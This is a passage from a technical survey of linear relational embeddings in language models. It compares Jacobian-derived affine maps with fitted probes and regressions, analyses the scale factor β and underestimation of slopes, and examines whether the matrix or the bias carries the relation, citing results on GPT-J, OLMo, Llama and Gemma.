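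This makes regression nearly unusable for capitals. A regression fitted to eight countries other than Japan can only mix the object states for those countries' capitals, and such a mixture is unlikely to rank "Tokyo" first. Regression has a better chance with instruments, because the dataset contains only six instruments and the eight example musicians may cover most of them. The Jacobian map doesn't have this limitation, because the derivatives also cover directions in which the eight examples don't differ.

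Stein's lemma suggests that the Jacobian method outperformed the regression because it needs less data. If the subject states were normally distributed, the average Jacobian would estimate the same matrix as the regression, but from far fewer subjects. A regression on several hundred subjects might have done better, and some relations are large enough to try it. For example, GPT-J correctly names the country of about 565 landmarks.

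The regression baseline also can't show whether the hardest relations are affine. No linear method exceeded 6% on company CEOs, which Hernandez and colleagues take as a sign of nonlinear decoding. But nearly every company in the dataset has a different CEO, so a regression fitted to eight companies would have failed on the others even if the relation were perfectly affine. The main evidence for nonlinear decoding is therefore the Jacobian map's failure, and the toy case shows how a Jacobian map can fail on a relation that an affine map fits.

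### A probe trained on the model's probabilities

Valer and colleagues tested the fitting approach with plenty of data. Their KL-based relational probe is designed for questions with a short list of possible answers. Each answer $y$ gets a weight vector $w_y$ and a constant $b_y$, and the probe assigns it the probability

$$p(y \mid s) = \frac{\exp(w_y^\top s + b_y)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(w_{y'}^\top s + b_{y'})}$$

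Training minimizes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between these probabilities and the model's own. The divergence is zero when the two match and grows as they differ more. The target is the model's output, so nobody has to label the data.

The subjects here are whole sentences. The probe receives the hidden state from a prompt containing only the sentence and predicts how the model would answer if the prompt also asked a question about the sentence, such as what tense it is in. Valer and colleagues used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion), training the probe on 80% of each dataset and testing it on the rest. As a control, they trained the same probe after shuffling the hidden states among the sentences.

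These are F1 scores against the model's own answers at a middle layer:

| Question | Possible answers | Sentences | Gemma 2, shuffled | Gemma 2, Jacobian map | Gemma 2, probe | Llama 3.1, shuffled | Llama 3.1, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20 | 9,542 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| Tense | 3 | 10,000 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| Fact or opinion | 2 | 8,090 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
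| True or false | 2 | 9,123 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.94 |

Tense provides the strongest evidence for fitting the map. Gemma's answers vary a lot between sentences, and the probe reproduces nearly all of them, while the Jacobian map reproduces less than half. Valer and colleagues conclude that the Jacobian method misses linear structure that their probe finds. In both models, the two methods gave comparable results only for true and false statements. The probe also required much less computation.

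The probe must be reproducing many of the model's errors, because it agrees with the model's answers much more than with the correct labels on tasks the model often gets wrong. Gemma scores only 0.70 at recognizing true statements, and the probe scores 0.90 against Gemma's answers but 0.72 against the truth. For fact and opinion in Llama, the probe scores 0.88 against the model and 0.63 against the correct labels. A classifier that had learned to recognize tense or language by itself, without tracking the model, wouldn't reproduce the model's errors. Where the model is usually right, such a classifier is hard to tell apart from a probe that tracks the model. Llama identifies the language with an F1 of 0.97, so any good language classifier would agree with it.

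The comparison with the Jacobian map is less solid, because the two methods had different targets. The probe's prompts begin with a system message that lists the possible answers, while the Jacobian method uses a different template, and the models answer differently with it. For languages in Gemma, the Jacobian map had a divergence of 0.45 and the probe had 2.19, even though the probe is trained to minimize this divergence. The Jacobian map had the easier target, because Gemma kept giving the same two answers with the Jacobian template.

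The probe also had much more training data, about 6,500 to 8,000 sentences per question. Valer and colleagues computed each Jacobian map from five examples and used another tenth of the data to choose its settings. In four of the eight combinations of model and question, the best scale factor was 5, the largest they tried, so a wider search might have improved the Jacobian maps.

Finally, the probe chooses among 2 to 20 answers. For tense in Llama, it has about 12,000 parameters, compared with nearly 17 million for a map that produces a full object state. A probe is sensible for tense, but it wouldn't work for capitals, because it would have no training example for any capital in the test set. The Jacobian map can produce an answer that none of its examples had, because it uses the model's own decoder head.

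The best fit also depends on the training objective. Valer and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine on Llama's top answers, and it matched those answers about as well as the probe did, with F1 scores from 0.85 to 0.98. But its divergence from Llama's probabilities was 0.76 for tense, compared with 0.02 for the probe. A linear readout can therefore match the model's top answers without reproducing its uncertainty.

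### Maps trained on the correct answers

Christ and colleagues used the original relations and GPT-J again, but trained their maps instead of computing them from derivatives. They kept the language model fixed, passed each map's output through the decoder head, and adjusted the maps to make the correct object more likely. They mainly wanted to compress all the maps into one small model. The trained maps scored clearly above the 0.41 average of their Jacobian maps.

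The Jacobian baseline seems weaker than it needed to be. Christ and colleagues' formula for it has no scale factor. In the original experiments, the average was 0.43 without a scale factor and 0.59 with the best one, so the baseline's 0.41 is about what one would expect without scaling. Part of the trained maps' lead may come from this omission.

A bigger problem is that the scores in this comparison come from maps trained to convergence on the same dataset. An affine map on 4,096 dimensions can fit any outputs for up to 4,097 subjects, if no subject state is an affine combination of the others. The largest relation in the dataset has 994 facts, so an unrestricted map could learn every country's capital even if the capitals were reassigned at random. A high score on the training subjects is not evidence of linearity unless something limits what the map can memorize.

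The compression does impose such a limit. When Christ and colleagues replaced the subject and object vectors with random ones, small versions of their model couldn't learn the training facts, so these versions must normally rely on some structure in GPT-J's vectors. But the proper test is on new subjects. With a quarter of the facts held out, the compressed maps matched or beat the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer in 34 of the 47 relations.

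These results don't show whether fitting or differentiation works better, because a compressed model for all relations is not the best affine map for each. The fitted maps of Lu and colleagues, which averaged between 0.53 and 0.56 on held-out facts, better indicate what regression can achieve. Those averages are close to the 0.59 for scaled Jacobian maps in GPT-J, although the models and relations differ.

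### Linearity as a property of the predictions

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves that when two models assign the same probabilities to every text, one version of relational linearity holds for a relation in both models or in neither. This matters for both approaches because two such models could still have completely different hidden states. If a relation were affine in only one of them, its linearity would be an accident of how training arranged the vectors.

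They write the model's prediction as $p(y \mid x) \propto \exp(f(x)^\top g(y))$, where $f(x)$ is the final-layer vector at the end of text $x$ and $g(y)$ is the decoder's vector for token $y$. A model represents a question $q$ linearly if there are a matrix $A$ and a vector $a$ such that

$$f(s\,q) = A f(s) + a$$

for every text $s$, where $s\,q$ is the text followed by the question. The equation only has to hold in a chosen set of directions, such as the one that separates "yes" from "no".

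Now take a second model, with vectors $\tilde f$, that makes exactly the same predictions. In the simplest case, both have the same number of dimensions and make full use of them. An earlier theorem then guarantees a single invertible matrix $M$ with $f(x) = M\tilde f(x)$ for all texts. Substituting this into the equation gives

$$\tilde f(s\,q) = M^{-1}\bigl(A M \tilde f(s) + a\bigr) = (M^{-1}AM)\,\tilde f(s) + M^{-1}a$$

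which is again affine. The contribution of Marconato and colleagues is to extend this to models with different numbers of dimensions, or with directions that have no effect on the predictions. Two equivalent models can differ arbitrarily in such directions, so the theorem requires that the linear relationship involve only directions that do affect the predictions. Under that condition, either all models with the same next-token distribution represent the question linearly or none do.

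The theorem gives some support to the fitting approach. If the distribution determines whether an affine map exists, it makes sense to ask whether one exists without considering how a particular network computes the answer. Marconato and colleagues also show that relational linearity guarantees the existence of a probe of the kind that Valer and colleagues train, with $w_y = A^\top g(y)$, if the chosen directions include the differences between the answers' vectors. A well-trained probe that fails is therefore evidence against relational linearity.

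The theorem doesn't transfer easily to the maps in GPT-J. It relates final-layer vectors to each other, while an LRE starts from an intermediate layer, and two models with identical predictions could organize their intermediate layers differently. It also requires the affine relationship to hold exactly for every possible text, including nonsense, while real LREs are approximate and apply to the subjects of one relation. Separately trained models never have identical predictions, and Marconato and colleagues give reasons why even large models may not match the true distribution of text. GPT-J and GPT-2 XL tend to be linear on the same relations, which is in keeping with the theorem but doesn't follow from it.

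### Which question each method answers

A fitted map tests whether the answer can be read linearly from the subject state. The test is convincing only if the map is fitted on many subjects to predict the model's own answers, then checked on new subjects. Even then, the map can succeed by using information that the model ignores. A Jacobian map describes how the model's answer responds to changes in the subject state. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of interpretability research, draws the same distinction for lenses. In its account, lenses that decode a state directly or through a fitted map mainly estimate the next token, while the Jacobian lens shows how the state influences the output and is more useful for interventions. Consistent with this, the clearest advantage of Chanin and colleagues' Jacobian directions over a trained classifier was in changing the answer.

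The two questions overlap when a Jacobian map succeeds on new subjects, as it does for capitals and past tenses. The map is affine, so its success also proves that a working affine map exists. When it fails, we can still learn about the model from the failure. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) makes this point about the related Jacobian lens, which comes from the model's own derivatives rather than a decoding objective. If a fitted map worked where the Jacobian map didn't, we would learn that the model's response near individual subjects differs from the trend across subjects, as in the toy case with guitarists and trumpeters.

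## Why the estimated slope is too small and how scaling corrects it

Multiplying a Jacobian map's matrix by a number larger than 1 makes the map give more correct answers. For GPT-J, a scale factor β of 2.25 raises average faithfulness from 0.43 to 0.59. Scaling changes the size of the matrix's output but not its direction, so for many subjects the unscaled map was already moving the object state in the right direction, but not far enough.

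Scaling can change the top token because β multiplies only the matrix term $Ws$, which depends on the subject, and not the bias, which is the same for every subject. Doubling the map's whole output would not change the ranking of tokens, because the decoder head normalizes its input. A scale factor of 2.25 therefore gives the same ranking as leaving the matrix alone and shrinking the bias to 44% of its size. According to Rohweder and colleagues, without scaling the bias dominates and the map returns much the same object for every subject.

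### Measuring the shortfall

Hernandez and colleagues check the slope against an exact calculation. If one moves in a straight line from one subject state $s_1$ to another, $s_2$, the derivatives along the way add up to the whole change in the object state:

$$F(s_2) - F(s_1) = \int_0^1 J\bigl(s_1 + t(s_2 - s_1)\bigr)\,(s_2 - s_1)\,dt$$

The map's estimate of the same change is $W(s_2 - s_1)$, which replaces the average Jacobian along the path with the average Jacobian at the reference subjects. If the function is steeper between subjects than at the subjects themselves, the estimate is too small.

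To get a single number, let $u$ be the vector of length 1 that points in the direction of the actual change. The underestimation ratio is the size of the actual change divided by the part of the estimate that points the same way:

$$r = \frac{\lVert F(s_2) - F(s_1)\rVert}{u^\top W (s_2 - s_1)}$$

Hernandez and colleagues report it for four relations:

| Relation | Underestimation ratio |
|---|---|
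| Person, sport | 2.5 ± 1.0 |
| Object, superclass | 3.1 ± 0.5 |
| Country, capital city | 4.2 ± 1.0 |
| First name, birthplace | 4.3 ± 1.0 |

A ratio of 4.2 could mean that the estimated change points in the right direction but is 4.2 times too short. It could also mean that the estimated change has the right length but points 76 degrees away from the actual change, because the ratio uses only the part of the estimated change along $u$. Scaling can correct the length of the estimated change but not its direction.

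The two errors call for different values of β. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the estimated and the actual change. The multiple of the estimate that comes closest to the actual change is

$$\beta^* = r\cos^2\theta$$

If the estimated changes had the right length but the wrong direction, $r$ would be $1/\cos\theta$ and the best multiplier would be $\cos\theta$, which is below 1. GPT-J does best with a multiplier well above 1, so the estimated changes are probably too short. This is not quite a proof, because faithfulness depends on the top token and not on distance. The formula also shows why the best β can be smaller than all four ratios. For capitals, a ratio of 4.2 and a β of 2.25 would be consistent if the estimate were off by about 43 degrees.

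### Flat at the subjects, steep between them

In the toy case with guitarists and trumpeters, the slope came out too small because the function was flat at the subjects and steep between them. A less extreme version is $\tanh(s)$ with subjects at −2 and 2. The local slope at both subjects is 0.071, while the line between them has a slope of 0.482, so the derivative is too small by a factor of 6.8. This example illustrates how a shortfall can arise, but it is not the established cause of the one in GPT-J.

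There is some evidence that language models have this shape. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "was in". They replaced the hidden state at the last token, after the first layer of a small Qwen2 model, with 50 mixtures of the two prompts' states. As the mixture shifted from one prompt's state to the other's, the output hardly changed at first, jumped somewhere in the middle, and then hardly changed again. But for prompts with similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate.

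On 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and after more training, while models with random weights gave almost straight lines. Training therefore seems to produce the flat areas. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

Either case may apply to an LRE. Two musicians in the same sentence are more alike than two unrelated prompts, and if they behaved like "mist" and "dust", there would be little to correct. The map also starts from the subject's last token, usually at a later layer. In a slightly larger Qwen2 model, replacing after layer 7 made the curve smoother, but it still had a clear jump. Ratios of 2.5 to 4.3 would fit a mild version of this curve.

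Another possible cause of flatness is the last layer. In *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026) apply the Jacobian method to vision-language models, which convert an image into vectors that a language model reads like tokens. They point out that inputs with the same next token end up with almost identical final-layer states, so the last step behaves like a smoothed step function, whose derivatives are noisy estimates of the overall slope. For open questions, such as which word best describes an object's color, they instead take the object state from the second-to-last layer and report better results. Final-layer flatness may also explain why Chanin and colleagues got better classification with an earlier object layer. If it causes the underestimation, the underestimation ratio should fall when measured at an earlier object layer.

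### Layer normalization

Hernandez and colleagues instead point to layer normalization, which discards the length of both the subject state and the object state. They conclude that the Jacobian may therefore estimate the direction of a change well but its size badly. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* endorses this explanation in a footnote. As stated, the argument explains why the size could be wrong, but not why it is too small.

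The extreme case is a function that ignores the length of $s$ entirely, so that $F(ts) = F(s)$ for every positive number $t$. The left side then doesn't change with $t$, so its derivative is zero. At $t = 1$ this gives

$$J(s)\,s = 0$$

By Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions, the Jacobian at Miles Davis's subject state would map that state to zero.

That can indeed make an averaged slope too small. Let $F(s) = s/\lVert s\rVert$, which does nothing but normalize, and take $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ as the reference subjects. The Jacobians are

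$$J_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The actual change from the first subject to the second is $(-1, 1)$, but the map gives $(-0.5, 0.5)$. This change has the right direction but half the correct length, so scaling by β = 2 corrects it.

But the effect nearly disappears with more reference subjects. With eight mutually orthogonal subjects, each Jacobian maps its own subject's direction to zero, but the other seven Jacobians do not. The ratio between two of those subjects is then 8/7, or about 1.14. For two new subjects orthogonal to each other and to all eight, it is exactly 1. A single normalization therefore doesn't come close to producing the measured ratios. The effect may compound over the roughly twenty layers between the subject state and the object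 state, but showing this would need a separate argument.

Real models also only approach the extreme case. Each layer reads a normalized copy of the hidden state, but adds its output to the original. If the next layer adds $m$ to $s$, the result is $s + m$. Doubling $s$ leaves $m$ as it was, and the result becomes $2s + m$, which points in a different direction. The layer after that can tell the difference. A long subject state thus resists the updates from later layers more than a short one, and its length does affect the answer. (Normalization layers also add a tiny constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, but this hardly matters for vectors of ordinary size.)

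### The detached Jacobian

Computing the derivative differently can avoid the vanishing product $J(s)s$. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) treats the number that each normalization divides by, the attention weights, and the nonlinear factor in each MLP's activation function as constants during differentiation. This changes only the derivative computation, so the model's predictions stay the same.

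For example, normalizing $(3, 4)$ means dividing by 5, which gives $(0.6, 0.8)$. The ordinary Jacobian includes the effect of the divisor growing with the vector, so its product with $(3, 4)$ is zero. If the divisor is held fixed at 5, the Jacobian is one fifth of the identity matrix, and its product with $(3, 4)$ is the full output, $(0.6, 0.8)$.

Golden calls the result a detached Jacobian. For a whole model, it has one matrix per input token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's vector and adding the products gives the final hidden state. This works in models whose layers add no constant terms. In models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, the relative error was about one in a million at 32-bit precision. The same calculation with the ordinary Jacobian didn't reproduce the output.

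The detached Jacobian needs neither a bias nor a scale factor, but it's the wrong matrix for an LRE because a relation's map has to work for other subjects. Golden notes that the detached Jacobian is accurate only at the input where one computes it, and not even at nearby inputs. In the example, doubling the input to $(6, 8)$ leaves the true output at $(0.6, 0.8)$. The ordinary tangent gives this output, while the detached matrix gives $(1.2, 1.6)$.

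### How researchers choose β

For GPT-J, Hernandez and colleagues tried values from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25, with the layer for each relation fixed. Some of the results:

| β | Average faithfulness | Correlation with causality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| 1.5 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| 2.25 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.71 |

The value β = 2.25 was chosen to make faithfulness and causality agree, which is an odd criterion for correcting a slope, since a correct slope has no particular reason to do this. The choice made little difference in practice, because faithfulness peaks at the same value. Setting β too high also lowers faithfulness much less than omitting it. Raising β from 2.25 to 5 lowers faithfulness by 0.07, while reducing it to 1, which removes the correction, lowers it by 0.16.

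Later studies have used quite different values:

| Study | Scale factor | Chosen separately for each |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and colleagues | 2.25 for GPT-J, from a range of 0 to 5 | model |
| *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* | 7 | dataset |
| Merullo and colleagues | from a range of 0 to 5 | model and relation |
| Rohweder and colleagues | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 or 5 | relation |
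| Valer and colleagues | 0.5 to 5 in steps of 0.5 | model and question |

Merullo and colleagues switched to one β per relation to avoid putting some relations at a disadvantage. The measured ratios support this choice, since capitals seem to need a larger correction than sports. Their main conclusions don't depend on it, because they rely on causality. The choice matters more for Rohweder and colleagues, who want to predict faithfulness. They say their tuning follows the original protocol, but Hernandez and colleagues used only one β for all of GPT-J's relations.

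A scale factor of 7 worked best on the word pairs in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*. That study also used GPT-J, so the best scale factor can't depend on the model alone. At 7, the bias has only a seventh of its original weight relative to the matrix term, and the affine map is already close to the matrix term by itself.

Valer and colleagues say the method is "highly sensitive" to settings such as β and that this leads to inconsistent results. GPT-J's average scores don't look sensitive to β near the peak, but an average over 46 relations can be flat even if each relation's score peaks sharply at a different β. The best values Valer and colleagues found range from 0.5 to 5, the lowest and highest they tried. The value of 0.5 was best for Gemma 2 on classifying sentences as fact or opinion, where the model gives nearly the same answer to every sentence. A map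 can best match this by giving the subject less weight, which is hard to describe as correcting an underestimated slope.

### Two formulas for the scaled map

The studies also disagree on what β multiplies. In the original map it multiplies only the matrix term, and the bias stays as it was:

$$\beta W s + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bigl(F(s_i) - J_i s_i\bigr)$$

(The context $c_i$ is left out here for brevity.) Rohweder and colleagues scale the Jacobian inside the bias as well, which gives

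$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bigl[F(s_i) + \beta J_i (s - s_i)\bigr]$$

With β = 1 the two are the same. Otherwise the original exceeds the second version by the constant vector

$$(\beta - 1)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i s_i$$

For example, the tangent to $x^2$ at $x = 3$ is $6x - 9$. With β = 2, the original formula doubles the slope and keeps the line's value at $x = 0$ fixed. This gives $12x - 9$, which equals 27 at $x = 3$, where the true value is 9. The second formula also doubles the slope, but it keeps the line's value fixed at the point where we took the derivative. This gives $12x - 27$, which still equals 9 at $x = 3$.

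The second version makes more sense as a slope correction, because the model's output at the reference subjects is known exactly and there is no reason to lose accuracy there to make the map steeper. With a single reference subject, the original gives the wrong output even for that subject unless $J_1 s_1$ is zero.

By Euler's theorem, the average of $J_i s_i$ would be zero if the model's output did not depend on the length of the subject state. The two formulas would therefore be the same if the layer-normalization account held in its extreme form. There is some evidence that they differ. Rohweder and colleagues took eight French people as reference subjects, computed their Jacobians in OLMo with the prompt "{} is known for", and decoded the average of $J_i s_i$. The top tokens included the French words "Une" and "fils", which would be unlikely if the average were only numerical noise. However,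 decoding doesn't measure the vector's length, so the practical difference between the formulas could still be small.

The disagreement is another reason not to compare the GPT-J and OLMo scores directly, since they come from different formulas as well as different models. For the same reason, a value of β from one study doesn't carry over to the other study's formula.

Even after scaling, the constant term (the bias) remains large. At β = 3 in OLMo, the matrix term was about 0.8 times as long as the constant term for capitals and largest cities, and 0.4 to 0.6 times as long for athletes' sports and positions. De Senneville and colleagues found the same imbalance with images. When they asked about an object's color, the constant term alone made "blue" about 33 times as likely as "red", and "gray" about 49 times as likely as "silver". They therefore dropped it from the scores, and for open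 questions used it only to shortlist possible answers.

Without a constant, β has no effect, because it changes only the output's overall length, which the decoder head ignores. Rohweder and colleagues also left out the constant in a related readout, which they use to predict how faithful a relation's map will be. They also tried keeping the constant, tuning β on 15 relations and testing the predictions on the other 13. This beat the version without a constant in only 1% of 2,000 random splits.

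### Correction or free parameter?

The underestimation ratios are the main reason to call β a correction. They compare the matrix with the model's actual outputs, without using faithfulness, and they are well above 1 in all four relations. β is also a single number per model, which leaves little room for overfitting. It can't encode which capital belongs to which country, and one value improves average faithfulness over 46 relations by 0.16.

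But none of these studies sets β from the ratios. They all search for a value that improves some score, and the score favors overshooting. If the right object ranks second because the bias favors a more common one, a larger β can put it first, even if the object state then moves further than it does in the model. The β that gives the best faithfulness may therefore be larger than the one that best corrects the slope. β is also only a tuned parameter when it is chosen separately for each relation, using the same subjects that are used to score the map.

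The original claim that the map requires no training therefore needs a small qualification. The derivatives alone give 0.43 for GPT-J, and the other 0.16 comes from the multiplier β, which Hernandez and colleagues chose by looking at results. Removing the qualification would probably take little work, because the procedure already records the subject and object states of the eight reference subjects. One could compute the best multiplier $\beta^*$ for each of the 28 pairs among them and set β to the average before testing the map.

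## Which part of the map carries the relation

To produce "Canberra", a map has to combine the fact that the country is Australia with the fact that the question is about its capital. The bias is the same for every country, so everything about Australia must come through the matrix. The relation could be in either part. The matrix might extract the capital from the facts in the subject state, or it might pass on a mixture of facts about Australia, with the bias favoring capitals over other kinds of answer.

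### Adding a constant to the subject state

One way to put the relation entirely in a constant is to add the same vector to every subject state:

$$T(s) = s + t, \qquad t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(F(s_i, c_i) - s_i\bigr)$$

Hernandez and colleagues call this map a translation. The idea comes from older word vectors, in which the same offset leads from "man" to "woman" and from "king" to "queen". The researchers estimated the translation and the Jacobian map from eight examples each, and the translation was much less faithful. They conclude that a good approximation needs both a matrix and a bias.

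This result is weaker than it seems, because a translation does have a matrix, the identity. The translation's failure shows that the identity is the wrong matrix, but not that each relation needs a different one. The identity could be wrong for reasons that have nothing to do with the relation. The subject state comes from a middle layer and the object state from the last, and the two layers may represent the same information in different directions. The translation also has no scale factor, so if subject states are short compared with $t$, every subject gets nearly the same output. Finally, it removes nothing from the subject state, so information such as Miles Davis's birthplace remains at full strength after the shift.

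A single matrix shared by many relations can help a lot. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested sums such as Athens − Greece + China, which should land near Beijing, on hidden states from Llama 2 7B. The nearest word was correct 47% of the time with raw states, and 80% of the time when they first multiplied every state by a matrix. They built this matrix by summing the weights of 80 attention heads that copy word meanings, without fitting it to any relation. The test is easier than faithfulness, since the right word only has to be the closest among the words in the task, and all the vectors come from the same layer. Still, the result suggests that translation on raw states fails largely because they contain irrelevant information, and that removing this information doesn't require a separate matrix for each relation.

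Adding a fixed vector $t$ cannot represent some relations. Feucht and colleagues point out that the relation between opposites is symmetric. If adding $t$ turns "possible" into "impossible", then adding $t$ again has to turn "impossible" back into "possible", so $t$ must be zero. A matrix can map each word to its opposite and back by reversing the sign of the component along one direction.

Later in the computation, a constant can carry the relation. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, decoded GPT-2 Medium's state at the last position layer by layer as the model named the capital of Poland. The top token was "Poland" until the MLP in layer 19 added a vector that changed it to "Warsaw". They then put vectors from a single prompt of this kind into nonsense text with no request for a capital, such as "table mug free China"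 repeated, and "Beijing" became the top token. Across all the countries they tried, the capital became the top token in 21.3% of cases, and its typical rank improved from about tenth to third. Equivalent vectors put the right word first in 53.5% of cases for capitalizing a word and 7.8% for forming the past tense.

The same vector could produce both Warsaw and Beijing because the last position already held the right country when the MLP added the vector. A translation of the subject state lacks that preparation. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick also found the mechanism only for one-to-one relations, where each subject has its own answer, so the mechanism wouldn't cover musicians and their instruments.

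### The matrix without the bias

The opposite experiment drops the constant and keeps only $Ws$. Xia and Kalita ran it in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, using word pairs from the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which ranges from noun plurals to animals and their shelters. They mostly used GPT-J, but also tested Llama-7B on plurals and on the colors of things in Czech, French, German, Hungarian, Portuguese, Serbian, Swedish and Turkish.

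| Model and relations | Full map | Matrix alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 14 relations between word forms | 95% | 90% |
| GPT-J, other relations | 61% | 40% |
| Llama-7B, plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese | 68% | 56% |
| Llama-7B, colors of things | 70% | 19% |

For word forms in GPT-J, the bias adds only five points. Xia and Kalita conclude that the model may encode such relations in a truly linear way, with no bias, as in Paccanaro and Hinton's original scheme. The matrix alone turned "child" into "children", "woman" into "women" and "teach" into "teacher", so it must carry the relation in these cases. If it only passed on what the model associates with a child, we would not expect the plural to rank first.

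However, some of the 90% probably comes from copying. Xia and Kalita counted how often the matrix's top token was the complete correct word and how often it was only the stem. For plurals, all 42 top tokens were complete words. For nouns ending in "-tion", 23 were complete, 11 were stems and 9 were wrong. For nouns ending in "-ness", 7 were complete, 35 were stems and 6 were wrong. If the model splits "righteousness" after "righteous", a map can be counted as correct for repeating the adjective, as with superlatives. The evidence that the matrix carries the relation is therefore strong for plurals and weak for "-ness".

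The scale factor of 7 already leaves the bias little weight in the full map, so it is less surprising that removing the bias lowers the score so little for word forms. For the same reason, the 21-point drop for the other relations is more surprising.

For prefixes, unlike other word forms, the full map does much better than the matrix alone, probably because the prefixed words have so few different first tokens. The 50 adjectives with "un-" begin with only 7 different tokens, and the 50 with "over-" with only 4. A constant that favors "un" is therefore right most of the time, while the matrix alone would have to produce the same token from 50 different adjectives.

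Colors are the clearest case where the bias matters. Adding the map's bias directly to the subject state, $s + b$, scored 45%, compared with 19% for the matrix alone. In GPT-J, additive versions also did well where the matrix alone fell far short of the full map, but they failed on word forms. Xia and Kalita take this as evidence that the matrix and the bias have complementary roles. The 45% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the most common color is right, since the bias could favor common colors whatever the subject is. But the full map scored 70%, far above either version alone, so both parts must contribute.

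According to Xia and Kalita, the matrix and the full map perform almost equally well across different types of language. But the gap for plurals in other languages is 12 points, more than twice the average gap for English word forms, although the models also differ. They give scores for only four of the eight languages. They also didn't test causality, so we don't know whether the matrix for a word form is as useful for editing as it is for reading.

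Another of their arguments is less convincing. They projected the vectors $s$, $\beta W s$ and $\beta W s + b$ onto a plane to see what each step does, and found that the matrix gives the cloud of points the right shape while the bias moves it most of the way to the right place. But one axis of the plane is the bias itself and the other is a random direction. The plot therefore shows the full length of $b$ but leaves out the other 4,094 dimensions, where the matrix could also be moving the points.

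### Combining the bias of one relation with the matrix of another

Rohweder and colleagues took the map apart in a different way. They kept the bias of one relation and borrowed the matrix from another relation with the same subjects, which gives, for instance,

$$\beta W_{\text{largest city}}\, s + b_{\text{capital}}$$

For Australia, this hybrid should give "Sydney" if the matrix selects the relation and "Canberra" if the bias does. The test on OLMo 3 7B used the sports and playing positions of 24 athletes, and the same 22 countries as the test of the bias, where the capital is not the largest city. The table shows how many answers were correct for the relation that supplied the bias.

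| Relation of the bias | Subjects | Its own matrix | The partner relation's matrix | Bias alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country, capital city | 22 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Country, largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Athlete, position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Athlete, sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 6 |

With the matrix for largest cities, the map still gave the correct capital for 12 countries, 11 of which the intact map also got right. For sports, the number of correct answers fell only from 22 to 21. The bias alone gave no correct capitals, and as a constant output it could have matched at most one of the 22 different capitals, so the hybrid's 12 correct answers depend on the borrowed matrix as well as on the bias.

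This can work because the decoder head's scores add up. If $u_t$ is the decoder's row for token $t$, the score of that token is

$$u_t^\top(\beta W s + b) = \beta\, u_t^\top W s + u_t^\top b$$

(The head also normalizes the vector, but this doesn't change the order of the tokens.) The matrix term gives points to tokens connected with the subject, and the bias gives points to tokens that suit the relation. With made-up numbers for Australia:

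| Token | Points from the largest-city matrix | Points from the capital bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sydney | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Paris | 0 | 3 | 3 |

"Canberra" scores highest when the matrix term and the bias are added, although the matrix term alone scores "Sydney" higher and the bias alone scores "Paris" equally high. Rohweder and colleagues conclude that the bias captures the relation, while the matrix term supplies information about the subject.

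*Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) gives independent evidence that language models add up contributions of these two kinds. It measures how much each attention head in Pythia-2.8B raises the scores of different answers, and which tokens the head reads from. Some heads read almost only from the subject. For Michael Jordan, one of them promotes "basketball" even when the prompt asks for his country. Others read almost only from the relation words and promote many sports or many countries, whoever the subject is. Replacing the output of these relation heads with output from prompts about other subjects made the model no worse on average. The right answer scores highest because both groups of heads promote it.

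The match with the two parts of an LRE is only approximate. Chughtai and colleagues also found mixed heads that do both jobs, and preliminary results suggest that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject. The relation can also affect a subject head indirectly, by changing how much the head attends to the subject. Any such influence would make the Jacobian, and so the matrix, depend on the relation.

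### How much the swap proves

The two relations in each pair are similar, which limits what the swap can show. When Rohweder and colleagues instead took the matrix from a prompt about the country's official currency, only 6 capitals and 5 largest cities were right, about half as many as with the relations' own matrices. A matrix term from the neutral prompt "{} is known for" did about as well, with 7 and 4. So how well the matrix works for countries depends on the prompt it came from. The matrices for capitals and largest cities may both emphasize cities more than the currency matrix does. The fixed scale factor might also suit the currency matrix less well. For athletes, the neutral matrix term worked almost as well as the original, getting 18 positions and 21 sports right. However, there are far fewer sports and positions than cities, and the bias alone gets about a quarter of the athletes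 right.

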